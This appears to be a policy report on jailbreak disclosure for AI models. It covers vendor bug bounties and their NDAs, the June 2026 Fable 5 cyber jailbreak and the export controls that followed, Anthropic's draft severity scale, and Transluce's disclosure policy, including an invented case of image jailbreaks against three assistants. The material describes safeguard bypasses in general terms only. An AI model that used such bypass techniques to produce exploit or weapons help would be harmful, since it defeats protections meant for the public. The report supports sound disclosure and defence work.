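OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) accepted applications for three weeks. It offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of the program's biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. By July 2026 OpenAI had doubled the maximum to $50,000 and planned to extend the bounty to future models, according to Pakistan Today's *Pakistani AI Researchers* (2026). OpenAI still selected participants from the applicants, and they had to sign an NDA before they could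 use the testing platform.

OpenAI also has a broader public programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, which it launched in March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The programme generally excludes jailbreaks, including those that produce rude language or easily searchable information. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific, practical fix.

OpenAI pays more for the most serious findings in its main bug bounty than for biological jailbreaks. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a new maximum in November for exceptional critical findings. That maximum is more than three times July's top reward for a biological jailbreak.

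### What an NDA prevents

The weapons bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic both bind researchers to a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Under OpenAI's terms, "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." Anthropic requires participants to get its express consent before disclosing any jailbreak outside the programme, even one it has already fixed.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that vendors need some secrecy until they have fixed a jailbreak. That need falls once the fix is in place, but these agreements continue. In effect, the agreements impose an embargo that only the vendor can end, which CERT/CC's deadline was meant to prevent.

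The agreements also make it harder to warn other companies. A researcher might sign OpenAI's NDA, find a universal jailbreak and discover that it also works on Anthropic's Claude. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the terms leave it unclear whether the researcher could tell Anthropic. OpenAI could pass on the warning itself, because both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members have agreed to share such information. But the public does not know how often they share it.

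A researcher who refuses to sign the NDA keeps the right to publish but gives up the bounty and the most direct route to the people who can fix the problem. Some capable testers seem to be making that choice. When OpenAI announced a biological bounty for GPT-5.5, critics on Hacker News complained that participants would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their submission. One commenter was interested in the work but thought the NDA asked too much. We can't tell from a few comments how many good testers stayed away, and as far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI has not had to stop offering the bounty for lack of applicants.

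Google places fewer restrictions on publication. In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Brown and Jaycox (2024) wrote that "we buy bugs, not silence". Google requires time to fix a flaw before it pays a reward, but does not try to control what researchers publish afterwards. However, its reward programme excludes jailbreaks, so someone who finds one is free to publish but has nobody at Google with whom to agree a date. The weapons bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic give researchers a contact but require them to get permission before publishing.

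### Who decides how serious a jailbreak is

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that OpenAI and Anthropic grade bounty submissions using rules that participants cannot see. Different vendors may therefore rate the same jailbreak very differently, and a researcher who disagrees with a rating cannot show which criterion the vendor got wrong. Gleave's organisation has contacts at many vendors and still reports disputes over severity. He and Barton-Cooper write that the vendors listen but set their own timetables and do not promise to act.

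Some grading criteria are public. OpenAI's 2025 terms defined full success as getting answers to all ten questions from a new chat without triggering moderation. Rewards for partial success were at OpenAI's discretion, so a team that got nine answers could not know in advance how much it would receive. Piao and colleagues also found four vendors with severity ratings for AI flaws, including Microsoft, which publishes its ratings in a table. Anthropic has since published a severity framework for jailbreaks used in cyberattacks.

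Vendors may have reason to keep their detailed criteria for weapons jailbreaks private, because a list of what counts as a dangerous answer could help someone plan an attack. They could still publish the factors they consider, such as how many requests the jailbreak works on and how much skill it takes. This would give researchers a basis for disputing a vendor's decision without revealing the sensitive details.

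### Why vendors exclude jailbreaks

Google has given the fullest explanation for excluding jailbreaks. Brown and Jaycox gave three reasons in December 2024. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person using it, which makes its effect on other users hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. Any model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, so fixing them all may be impossible.

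They also said their staff have trouble reproducing AI flaws. A model can give different answers to the same input, and a later version may behave differently, so even a well-written report with a video may not be enough. If the input fails, staff cannot tell whether the report is wrong, they have made a mistake, or the flaw appears only once in a hundred attempts. In its first year, Google's programme received more than 140 reports about generative AI. About one in six led to a fix or other mitigation, which is similar to the rate for its other products.

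In *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) defended the feedback button on the grounds that it automatically records details such as the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the problem and retrain the model. This is an advantage over an email with a screenshot. Google could keep this advantage and add a box for describing the method and a tracking number for the report.

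In an older copy of its rules on Bugcrowd, a bug bounty platform, OpenAI similarly argues that model safety issues are not separate bugs it can fix directly, and that they often need substantial research. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's reply to Google, that some fixes are quick, applies here too. Even when a fix is slow, the vendor can use a report to decide which classes of jailbreak to work on first.

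Google's reasons are better grounds for not paying for jailbreaks than for not receiving reports of them. Who reported a jailbreak first matters only if there is a reward, and a vendor that does not pay can thank everyone who reports the same one. The possibility of endless jailbreaks is likewise a reason to limit the budget and prioritize universal jailbreaks. Google seems to have recognized some of this tension, because Brown and Jaycox planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks and find ways to measure their impact.

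Anthropic has warned that without legitimate and well-paid reporting channels, a malicious researcher may have a reason to sell a jailbreak on the black market. A determined buyer might offer more than a $50,000 bounty, but the bounty gives someone who has spent weeks on a jailbreak a lawful way to earn money from it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that vendors may leave reports unanswered to limit their legal liability. Legal scholars have warned that a developer may avoid recording risks because the records could later help someone sue it for negligence, and acknowledging a report creates evidence that the vendor knew of the risk. This incentive is plausible, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer no direct evidence that it explains any particular unanswered report. An outsider could not tell whether a vendor was avoiding liability or had a small team with too many reports to answer.

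### Where image, audio and video jailbreaks fit

No programme described here lists image, audio or video jailbreaks as a category it accepts, and none of the 17 named types of flaw that Piao and colleagues counted refers specifically to those media. A programme that does list them could still exist, since ten vendors in their sample run private bounties whose scope only invited researchers can see.

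Some of the reasons for excluding jailbreaks are weaker when the output is a picture or a recording. Google's point about the user's own session assumes that the user is the main person affected, which is not true of a fake sexual image of somebody else. An older copy of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excluded answers to harmful questions if those answers were already available online. That makes sense for a recipe, but it doesn't cover a new fake image of a particular person.

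What a researcher calls an image-based attack may affect whether a vendor considers it. An altered photograph that makes a model misbehave could count as a jailbreak, an adversarial example or a prompt injection, and the Edinburgh figures suggest that vendors treat these labels very differently. OpenAI's public programme accepts reports of prompt injection if the attacker's text hijacks another person's AI agent at least half the time. VisInject's photographs almost never produced the chosen text, so they would fall far short of that rate. A more reliable attack might qualify if OpenAI counts text hidden in a picture.

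A text prompt that makes an image generator produce a forbidden image is harder to report as another type of flaw. The researcher's best chance with OpenAI's public programme is probably the exception for flaws that cause direct harm and have a specific fix. A report would be stronger if it identified the people at risk, gave the success rate over a stated number of attempts, and proposed a fix such as a check on finished images. However, OpenAI's wording refers to "user harm", so the exception may not cover harm to a person in the picture who isn't a user.

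## The Fable 5 jailbreak report of June 2026

Researchers who get no useful answer from a vendor can report a jailbreak to a government instead. Shane Jones tried this with DALL-E 3 in 2024, with little visible effect. In June 2026, Amazon told US officials about a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released two days earlier. The next day the government imposed export controls, and Anthropic took the model offline worldwide.

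The jailbreak concerned cyberattacks and involved no images or audio. It got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The case is still relevant to multimodal jailbreaks because it showed that a single report can cause every user to lose access to a model, whatever they use it for.

### From launch to return

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. According to a source close to the company, cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and officials had not objected.

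Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner and one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5's safeguards that week. According to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on Thursday 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. He added that the hacking abilities of all the leading models worried him. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

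On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get approval before giving any foreign national access to either version. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both versions down for everyone. Herrera and Nolan describe the order as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told them the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed the powers behind it for publicly accessible AI systems.

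The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new safety classifier.

### Whether Anthropic heard first

Anthropic probably heard about the jailbreak before the government did. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic" and that the matter escalated when Jassy spoke to the White House. They don't say when Amazon notified Anthropic. Their account of Jassy's calls comes from two sources familiar with Amazon, and Amazon has an interest in appearing to have told Anthropic first. Three days before their article, Kahn (2026) wrote in Fortune that it was unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic.

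Katie Moussouris, a security expert, writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that Anthropic privately sent her the researchers' paper and that nobody expected an export control. This suggests that Anthropic had the paper before Friday's order, but it does not show whether the company had it before Jassy's call.

Fable 5 had been public for two days when Jassy spoke to Bessent, so Anthropic had at most two days' notice unless Amazon had tested an earlier version. Amazon did not break the usual embargo by telling the government early, because CERT/CC's 45-day deadline applies to publication and a confidential report gives attackers nothing. The usual rules do not cover reports to a recipient that can order the product off the market.

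Amazon has neither confirmed nor denied this sequence. Its spokesperson said that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that the company does not share details of such discussions. The statement describes governments coming to Amazon for advice, but Axios reports that Amazon raised the jailbreak itself, as do Herrera and Nolan.

### What happened on the Friday

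David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's account on X the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises it. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had found the jailbreak, and that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei declined and the administration then acted "reluctantly". Sacks accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety after lobbying for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. He expected the restriction to end once Anthropic had fixed the problem.

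An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* instead ties the 90-minute deadline to the formal order, which arrived more than four hours later. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that evening, says that the order came at 5:21 p.m. without specific details and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

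Both sides agree that officials asked Anthropic to act before they issued the order and that Anthropic kept the model online. They disagree about how much time and explanation Anthropic got. If the Anthropic source is right about the 90 minutes, only the second of Sacks's two options, fixing the model or withdrawing it, was realistic, because the eventual fix took more than two weeks.

The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon over a separate dispute, which Sacks said was unrelated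 to the order. The government might therefore respond differently to a similar finding about another company's model.

### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic maintained from the first evening that the jailbreak was narrow. It said the demonstration it had seen revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, reported that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, had identified the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model tested, at least eight, could reproduce the one piece of exploit code. Anthropic had not mentioned that code on 12 June, so its first public account made the finding look less serious than its later one did.

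Sacks rejected the argument. He thought a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. Another official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they did not exceed the bar Mythos had set.

Anthropic looked at what the jailbreak had produced, while the administration worried about what the model could do without its safeguards. The administration's concern is reasonable, since a technique that gets past a safeguard once may lead to something more harmful. But the best evidence for that concern would be an answer that weaker models could not give, and no such answer is known.

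Moussouris sided with Anthropic. She had helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, and she serves on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. She concluded that the researchers had obtained ordinary defensive help and that this was not a bypass. She argued that trying to stop the model from giving such help would make it worse at repairing software.

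Anthropic had requested the review and chosen her to do it, so it was not independent. She told Matteo Wong of The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source said that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat" and suggested that her involvement had inflamed the dispute.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper, and acknowledged that her colleagues had not. The letter is good evidence that defenders valued the models, but it adds little about what Amazon found.

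The public learned about the technique from the vendor's side. Anthropic outlined it in its statement on 12 June, and Moussouris described it in more detail within days. By then Fable 5 was offline or being taken offline, so readers could not use the technique on it. Anthropic and Moussouris also considered the technique harmless. If the administration was right about the danger, however, they had disclosed a serious method well before the fix, a new classifier, was ready.

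### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic deliberately sets its safety classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this buffer a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that falls inside the margin, so the model breaks its rules without giving the user anything dangerous. Anthropic put Amazon's finding in this category, which helps explain how Amazon could report a bypass while Anthropic denied that anyone had reached the abilities it most wanted to protect.

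Anthropic nevertheless trained the new classifier to block the reported technique, and says it does so in over 99% of cases. As a result, the classifier also blocks more legitimate coding and debugging requests, though Anthropic did not say how many more. The company also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

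When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own tests showed that Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities. The fix may therefore have done more to satisfy the government than to limit what an attacker could obtain.

Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour could not "meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders. The 99% figure suggests that it could be fixed, at least for the exact technique, but the extra false alarms support the prediction that a fix would weaken the model for defenders. On 2 July, Moussouris argued in a follow-up that the restrictions were still slowing defenders down. The trade-off remained in October. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company's generally available models still block most cybersecurity work and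 that it is still trying to reduce false alarms. Security professionals who pass Anthropic's vetting can apply for one of three levels of access with less blocking.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

During the dispute, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Software security has a common scoring system for vulnerabilities, and Anthropic began drafting an equivalent for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) framework. Its five levels are CJS-0 (none or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

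An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria and adds the scores to get a provisional level.

| Criterion | Scores low when | Scores high when |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can do the same | The answers speed up even expert attackers |
| Breadth | The technique works on one vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
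| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public or very easy to find |

A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. An assessor may raise the provisional level, for example when no quick fix exists, but may not lower it. By Anthropic's account of its tests, Amazon's finding would probably score zero for capability gain. The jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline would then start at the lowest level, which would suit the company that led the drafting of the scale.

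Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have been severe, but the same jailbreak today would be CJS-0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

The draft treats universality as a matter of degree, under breadth, and refers readers to Anthropic's 30 June announcement for more detail. The announcement defines a universal jailbreak as one that "unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviors". Anthropic's separate *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* uses the term for a technique that reliably gets forbidden answers "regardless of the input prompt". A method that unlocked many kinds of cyberattack but needed careful rewording for each request would meet the first definition and might fail the second.

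The discoverability criterion scores a jailbreak higher if it has been posted online than if the researcher has kept it confidential. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, since more people can use a public method. But if vendors deal with the highest scores first, researchers who report confidentially may wait longer for a fix, which gives them a reason to publish. A vendor could avoid this by also scoring each confidential report as if the method had leaked.

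The scale would also work poorly for images. Free image generators can already make fake sexual pictures, so a jailbreak that got a leading model to make one might show no capability gain and score zero. A version for image generators would have to count the harm to the person in the picture separately from any advantage to the attacker.

### A reporting programme without an NDA

Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe its terms as markedly more open than usual. Anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA. Researchers may publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other affected vendors. Anthropic does not pay for reports. It also announced a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and promised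 to begin preliminary measures immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe kind.

These terms address several complaints about Anthropic's weapons bounty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the two programmes to outside pressure, because they see no sign that cyber jailbreaks are more dangerous. Anthropic announced the new programme on the day the controls ended, which supports their view. Researchers with jailbreaks in other areas, including images, gained nothing from it.

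Anthropic also promised that when it identifies a significant jailbreak, it will quickly investigate, notify "appropriate government counterparts", and share the resulting safeguards so that officials can test them. A researcher who reports a jailbreak only to Anthropic may therefore also be informing the US government. Anthropic did not define "significant", though the severity scale could eventually provide a threshold.

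### Telling a government

Jones's letters to the government did not get the product taken off sale, but officials acted within about a day of hearing from Jassy, whose company they already consulted. Access to officials probably mattered at least as much as the seriousness of the flaw.

A confidential report to a government makes most sense when a vendor has ignored the finder or when an attack seems imminent. It can also warn officials about a flaw that affects several companies. If the finder has already told the vendor, the vendor and the government should receive the same written evidence, including a comparison with other models. In June, Anthropic had to guess which report had prompted the order. It could have contested or accepted the finding sooner if it had had the document that officials were using.

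Government rules can also interfere with disclosure. Moussouris recalls that in 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, added controls on "intrusion software" worded so broadly that they covered vulnerability reporting. She served in the American expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions for defensive work. The Fable 5 order restricted access to models and did not cover jailbreak reports, but a broader order could make it risky to send a working jailbreak to a vendor or colleague abroad.

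### Disclosures after Fable 5

The government's response to the next prominent case was milder. OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to a small group of partners vetted by the government, then released it publicly on 9 July. *Policy Pulse* reported that Britain's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests within hours. These were broader than the jailbreak Anthropic had described, yet no comparable shutdown seems to have followed. The White House's prior approval of the release may have helped, and the finder was a government institute with established contacts at OpenAI.

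The shutdown seems to have influenced at least one prominent jailbreaker, Pliny the Liberator. In June he posted what he said was a bypass of Fable 5. Anthropic replied that it had found no evidence that anyone had got genuinely dangerous content past its strongest safeguards, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. In July Pliny said he had a universal jailbreak but was withholding it, citing the risk of further model bans. It is unclear whether he has since published the method or shared it with any vendor.

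His decision kept a potentially dangerous method from people who might have copied it. But if he told no vendor, nobody could build a filter for it, and others may find the same method. One person's decision does not establish a trend, though his reason would apply to anyone who depends on these models for work or research.

Reporting privately would not necessarily remove the risk he described. If the jailbreak worked on an Anthropic model, the company would probably consider it significant, and it has promised to report significant jailbreaks to the government.

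## Transluce's written disclosure policy

Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that evaluates AI models, wrote its disclosure rules in advance, whereas Pliny, Jones and Amazon each decided whom to tell after a jailbreak had been found. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, sets out which flaws staff will report to a developer before publication, how long they will wait, and what they may withhold. The policy applies to AI systems in general and has no separate rules for images, audio or video.

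Transluce gives two aims for the policy, and they can conflict. It wants to warn developers early when that is likely to reduce harm. It also wants to stay free to publish its research and to keep developers under pressure to fix what it finds.

### The AEF-1 standard

Transluce designed the policy to meet one of the rules in *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, a standard known as AEF-1. Transluce says the rule, numbered 5.4, is that evaluators publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they discover. Transluce doesn't mention a required embargo length, so evaluators with quite different policies could presumably comply. The standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio, a member that tests models for biological risks, says the forum's members developed it together.

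AEF-1 also has rules on independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) considers them full of loopholes. The checklist covers whether evaluators work for the developer at the time of the evaluation, but not whether they recently left the company or are discussing a job there. One of Bak-Coleman's examples is a researcher who consulted for OpenAI and later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating GPT-4o.

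These ties could affect disclosure, because an evaluator who hopes for more work or access from a vendor may grant extensions more readily. A written deadline makes such leniency easier to notice, but only if outsiders know when the vendor received the report. Transluce has not committed to publishing that date.

### Two classes of flaw

Transluce treats a reproducible flaw as a security vulnerability if it meets three conditions:

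1. The flaw is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
2. Malicious people could exploit it to cause concrete harm soon, and it would give them "meaningful uplift", or real help.
3. A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

This class covers traditional cybersecurity flaws and a "small minority" of weaknesses in a model's safeguards. Transluce's examples are weaknesses related to cyberattacks or biological weapons, and universal jailbreaks that people could use for such purposes.

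Transluce classes most of the other problems it studies, including manipulation, hate speech and the sexual grooming of minors, as behavioural flaws. It decides case by case whether to warn the developer about these before publishing. It considers whether a feasible fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in the time available, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. Publication may help customers choose a safer product while revealing little to attackers.

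An image jailbreak could fall into either class. Transluce would probably treat an altered photograph that gets an assistant to give advice on biological weapons as a security vulnerability, and a prompt that gets an image generator to draw hateful cartoons as a behavioural flaw. Fake sexual images of real people are harder to place. The harm is concrete and immediate, but as with Anthropic's draft severity scale, the uplift may count as small because free generators can already make such images.

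### Whether a jailbreak has a specific fix

If vendors are right that jailbreaks resist quick fixes, as they often say, many jailbreaks will fail the third condition. Transluce evidently thinks that some universal jailbreaks can meet it, because it lists them as an example of a security vulnerability. But it does not define a fix. Most jailbreaks of hosted models probably have one if Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 counts, but very few do if a fix has to remove the underlying weakness.

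Oddly, the stricter reading would class a jailbreak that nobody knows how to fix as a behavioural flaw, giving the developer of the affected model a weaker claim to early notice than a developer with an easier problem. This is partly reasonable, because an embargo is supposed to give the developer time for a repair, and without a repair it only keeps customers uninformed. But a developer can also use advance notice to suspend image uploads, watch its logs for the technique or close accounts that use it. A better test would be whether the developer could do anything useful with the time.

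Whether the condition holds can also depend on the model, since the same jailbreak may have a feasible fix on a hosted model but not on an open-weight one.

### Sixty days and five exceptions

Transluce will generally report a security vulnerability to the affected developers before disclosing it to the public. For publicly available systems, Transluce will generally wait at most 60 days after notifying the developers, but it can agree to wait longer if a developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw.

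The exception for information hazards matters most for jailbreaks. Transluce may withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as details that help someone make a biological weapon. The policy specifically mentions open-weight models and other systems that nobody can feasibly patch. Transluce may also give developers more detail than it publishes. The exception has no time limit, so Transluce could publish a short account on day 60 and withhold the method permanently. Transluce makes that decision itself, and the policy has no procedure for outside appeals.

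Transluce tries to give developers specific, reproducible examples of each flaw. The second exception allows it to withhold some attack strings, the inputs that trigger the flaw, so that it can check whether a fix works on examples the developer has not seen. A developer that received every example could block those inputs without fixing the underlying weakness.

Transluce may also skip advance notice to developers that have no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that have a record of retaliating against researchers. This exception gives vendors a reason to adopt a safe harbour. But judging by the Edinburgh study of 264 vendors, it could apply to most of them, and much of the harm from skipping notice would fall on the people who use their products. The remaining exceptions let Transluce redact sensitive personal information and depart from the policy when it has signed a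 binding agreement.

### An invented case

Suppose Transluce finds a way to alter images so that three AI assistants answer almost any request they should refuse, including requests about biological weapons. This case and its numbers are invented. Companies A and B host their models, while Company C has released an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. Transluce has 200 working images. It decides that a filter counts as a fix, treats the jailbreak as a security vulnerability, and notifies all three companies on the same day.

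| Who | Day 0 | Day 60 | What Transluce still withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies A and B | The method, 150 images, success rates and model versions | The results of a test with the other 50 images | The 50 images, if it plans another test |
| Company C | The same | The same, if C has released a safer version | The same |
| Firms that host C's model | The details, if Transluce chooses to share them | The public report | The method and images, unless it shared them earlier |
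| Everyone else | Nothing | The flaw's existence, its severity, the affected models and the companies' responses | All 200 images, the method and the dangerous answers |

By day 20, Company A has a filter that stops all 150 images it received. Transluce then tries the other 50. If 30 of them work, the filter blocks the examples A received but doesn't fix the underlying weakness. If none works, the result is encouraging but not conclusive. Even if the true success rate were 6%, which might be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, all 50 images would fail about one time in 20 (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05).

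The reserved images also lose their value quickly on a hosted model. Once Transluce has uploaded them, Company A may be able to find them in its logs, and some may already be there from the original research. Company A might also suspect that Transluce picked unusually difficult images after seeing the fix. Transluce could address this by publishing hashes of the 50 images on day 0. A hash is a short code that people can later check against the original. Anthropic publishes one for each software flaw it has yet to reveal. Unlike UniAttack's encrypted file, a hash has no key that could leak and expose the contents.

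Company B is still working on its filter on day 60 and asks for another 30 days. The policy allows an extension but does not specify whether A's customers and the users of C's model have to wait too. Transluce could publish a report on A alone, but attackers would learn from it what to try on B. A short extension for everyone seems reasonable if B can show real progress.

Company C's model is the hardest case because the copies already downloaded will stay vulnerable. Since the same images work on all three models, publishing the method to explain A's repair would also give people a way to attack those copies. Transluce would probably have to withhold the method long after A and B had fixed their products. It should still disclose on day 60 that the flaw exists, so that anyone running C's model knows to add a filter. They would need examples to build the filter and could get them through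 gated access, but the policy does not promise to provide any.

### Why embargoes have deadlines

A vendor can ignore a secret report with few consequences, while its users remain exposed to anyone else who finds the same flaw. A deadline means the vendor will eventually have to explain itself to customers. It also spares the researcher from deciding, after each request for more time, whether the vendor is stalling.

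Some evidence suggests that publicity speeds up repairs. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) combined records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus. It found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch a flaw, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The final version (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) reports about the same effect, with disclosure raising the probability of a patch at any given moment by a factor of nearly two and a half.

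The raw data look less favourable to disclosure. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blog post re-analysing the study's data, covers flaws from 2001 to 2003 and 2,081 patches. Flaws made public stayed unpatched longer than those reported only to the vendor. The blogger's explanation is that finders tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors fix those first.

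After adjusting for severity and other factors, the blogger concluded that patches for privately reported flaws took 35% longer. That would support Arora and colleagues, but the blogger seems to have read the result backwards. The model estimates the chance of a patch at each moment, so its positive coefficient for private reporting means that those flaws were patched sooner. The model also fits the data poorly, so the re-analysis is weak evidence either way.

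Even if Arora and colleagues are right about software, their result may not carry over to AI models. They could record the day a vendor released a patch. But a vendor under public pressure over a jailbreak can block the published examples within hours and announce a fix, so a faster response may not mean a safer model. Publicity also works partly through customers, who want flaws in their own software repaired, and the person harmed by a fake sexual image may not be a customer of the company whose model made it. For downloaded copies of an open-weight model, there is no repair for publicity to speed up.

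The study also measured how quickly vendors released patches, which is different from how much harm attackers did in the meantime. It is stronger evidence for having a deadline than for any particular number of days.

### What AI companies ask of other vendors

Many software researchers give vendors 90 days to release a patch. The security company Trail of Bits follows a "90+30" policy, similar to that of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software. If the vendor releases a patch within 90 days, Trail of Bits waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to install it.

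OpenAI and Anthropic have their own rules for flaws that they find in other people's software.

| Organisation | Usual time before publication | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Software flaws reported to it |
| Transluce | At most 60 days | Security vulnerabilities in public AI systems |
| Trail of Bits | 90 days, or 30 days after a timely patch | Software flaws it finds |
| Anthropic, until the end of 2026 | 90 days | Software flaws it finds |
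| Anthropic, from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for others | Software flaws it finds |
| OpenAI | No fixed time | Software flaws it finds |

The new deadlines appear in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. They apply to flaws that Anthropic reports on or after 1 January. Anthropic may publish earlier if a patch comes out first, and a vendor that is making progress can ask for another 14 days. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the target falls to seven days, which may be extended by seven more. After a patch, Anthropic generally waits 30 days before giving full technical details.

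Anthropic does not explain why it shortened the deadline. A plausible reason is that AI tools now find flaws so quickly that attackers may soon discover the same ones. But faster discovery does not give software maintainers more time for repairs. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Some of the reports were only days old, so the final share will probably be higher, but many projects may struggle to meet a 30-day deadline.

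OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) is more private. OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's consent and does "not commit to strict publication timelines". It may publish without consent if, for example, attackers are exploiting the flaw or the vendor is unlikely to act. This gives vendors more time for slow repairs, but they cannot tell how long they have before OpenAI publishes.

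Anthropic will soon expect other vendors to fix their most serious flaws within 30 days, but the NDA for its own weapons bounty has no such deadline. Jailbreaks may take longer to fix than ordinary bugs, but that justifies a longer deadline rather than none.

### When Transluce has signed an agreement

A developer may require Transluce to sign an NDA or accept other limits on publication in exchange for special access. If those terms conflict with the policy, Transluce promises to try in good faith to follow the policy's spirit as far as the agreement allows.

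This exception became relevant within three months, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November 2026 with Transluce, METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Their staff will examine OpenAI's models and safety work with access to internal material. The four organizations publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

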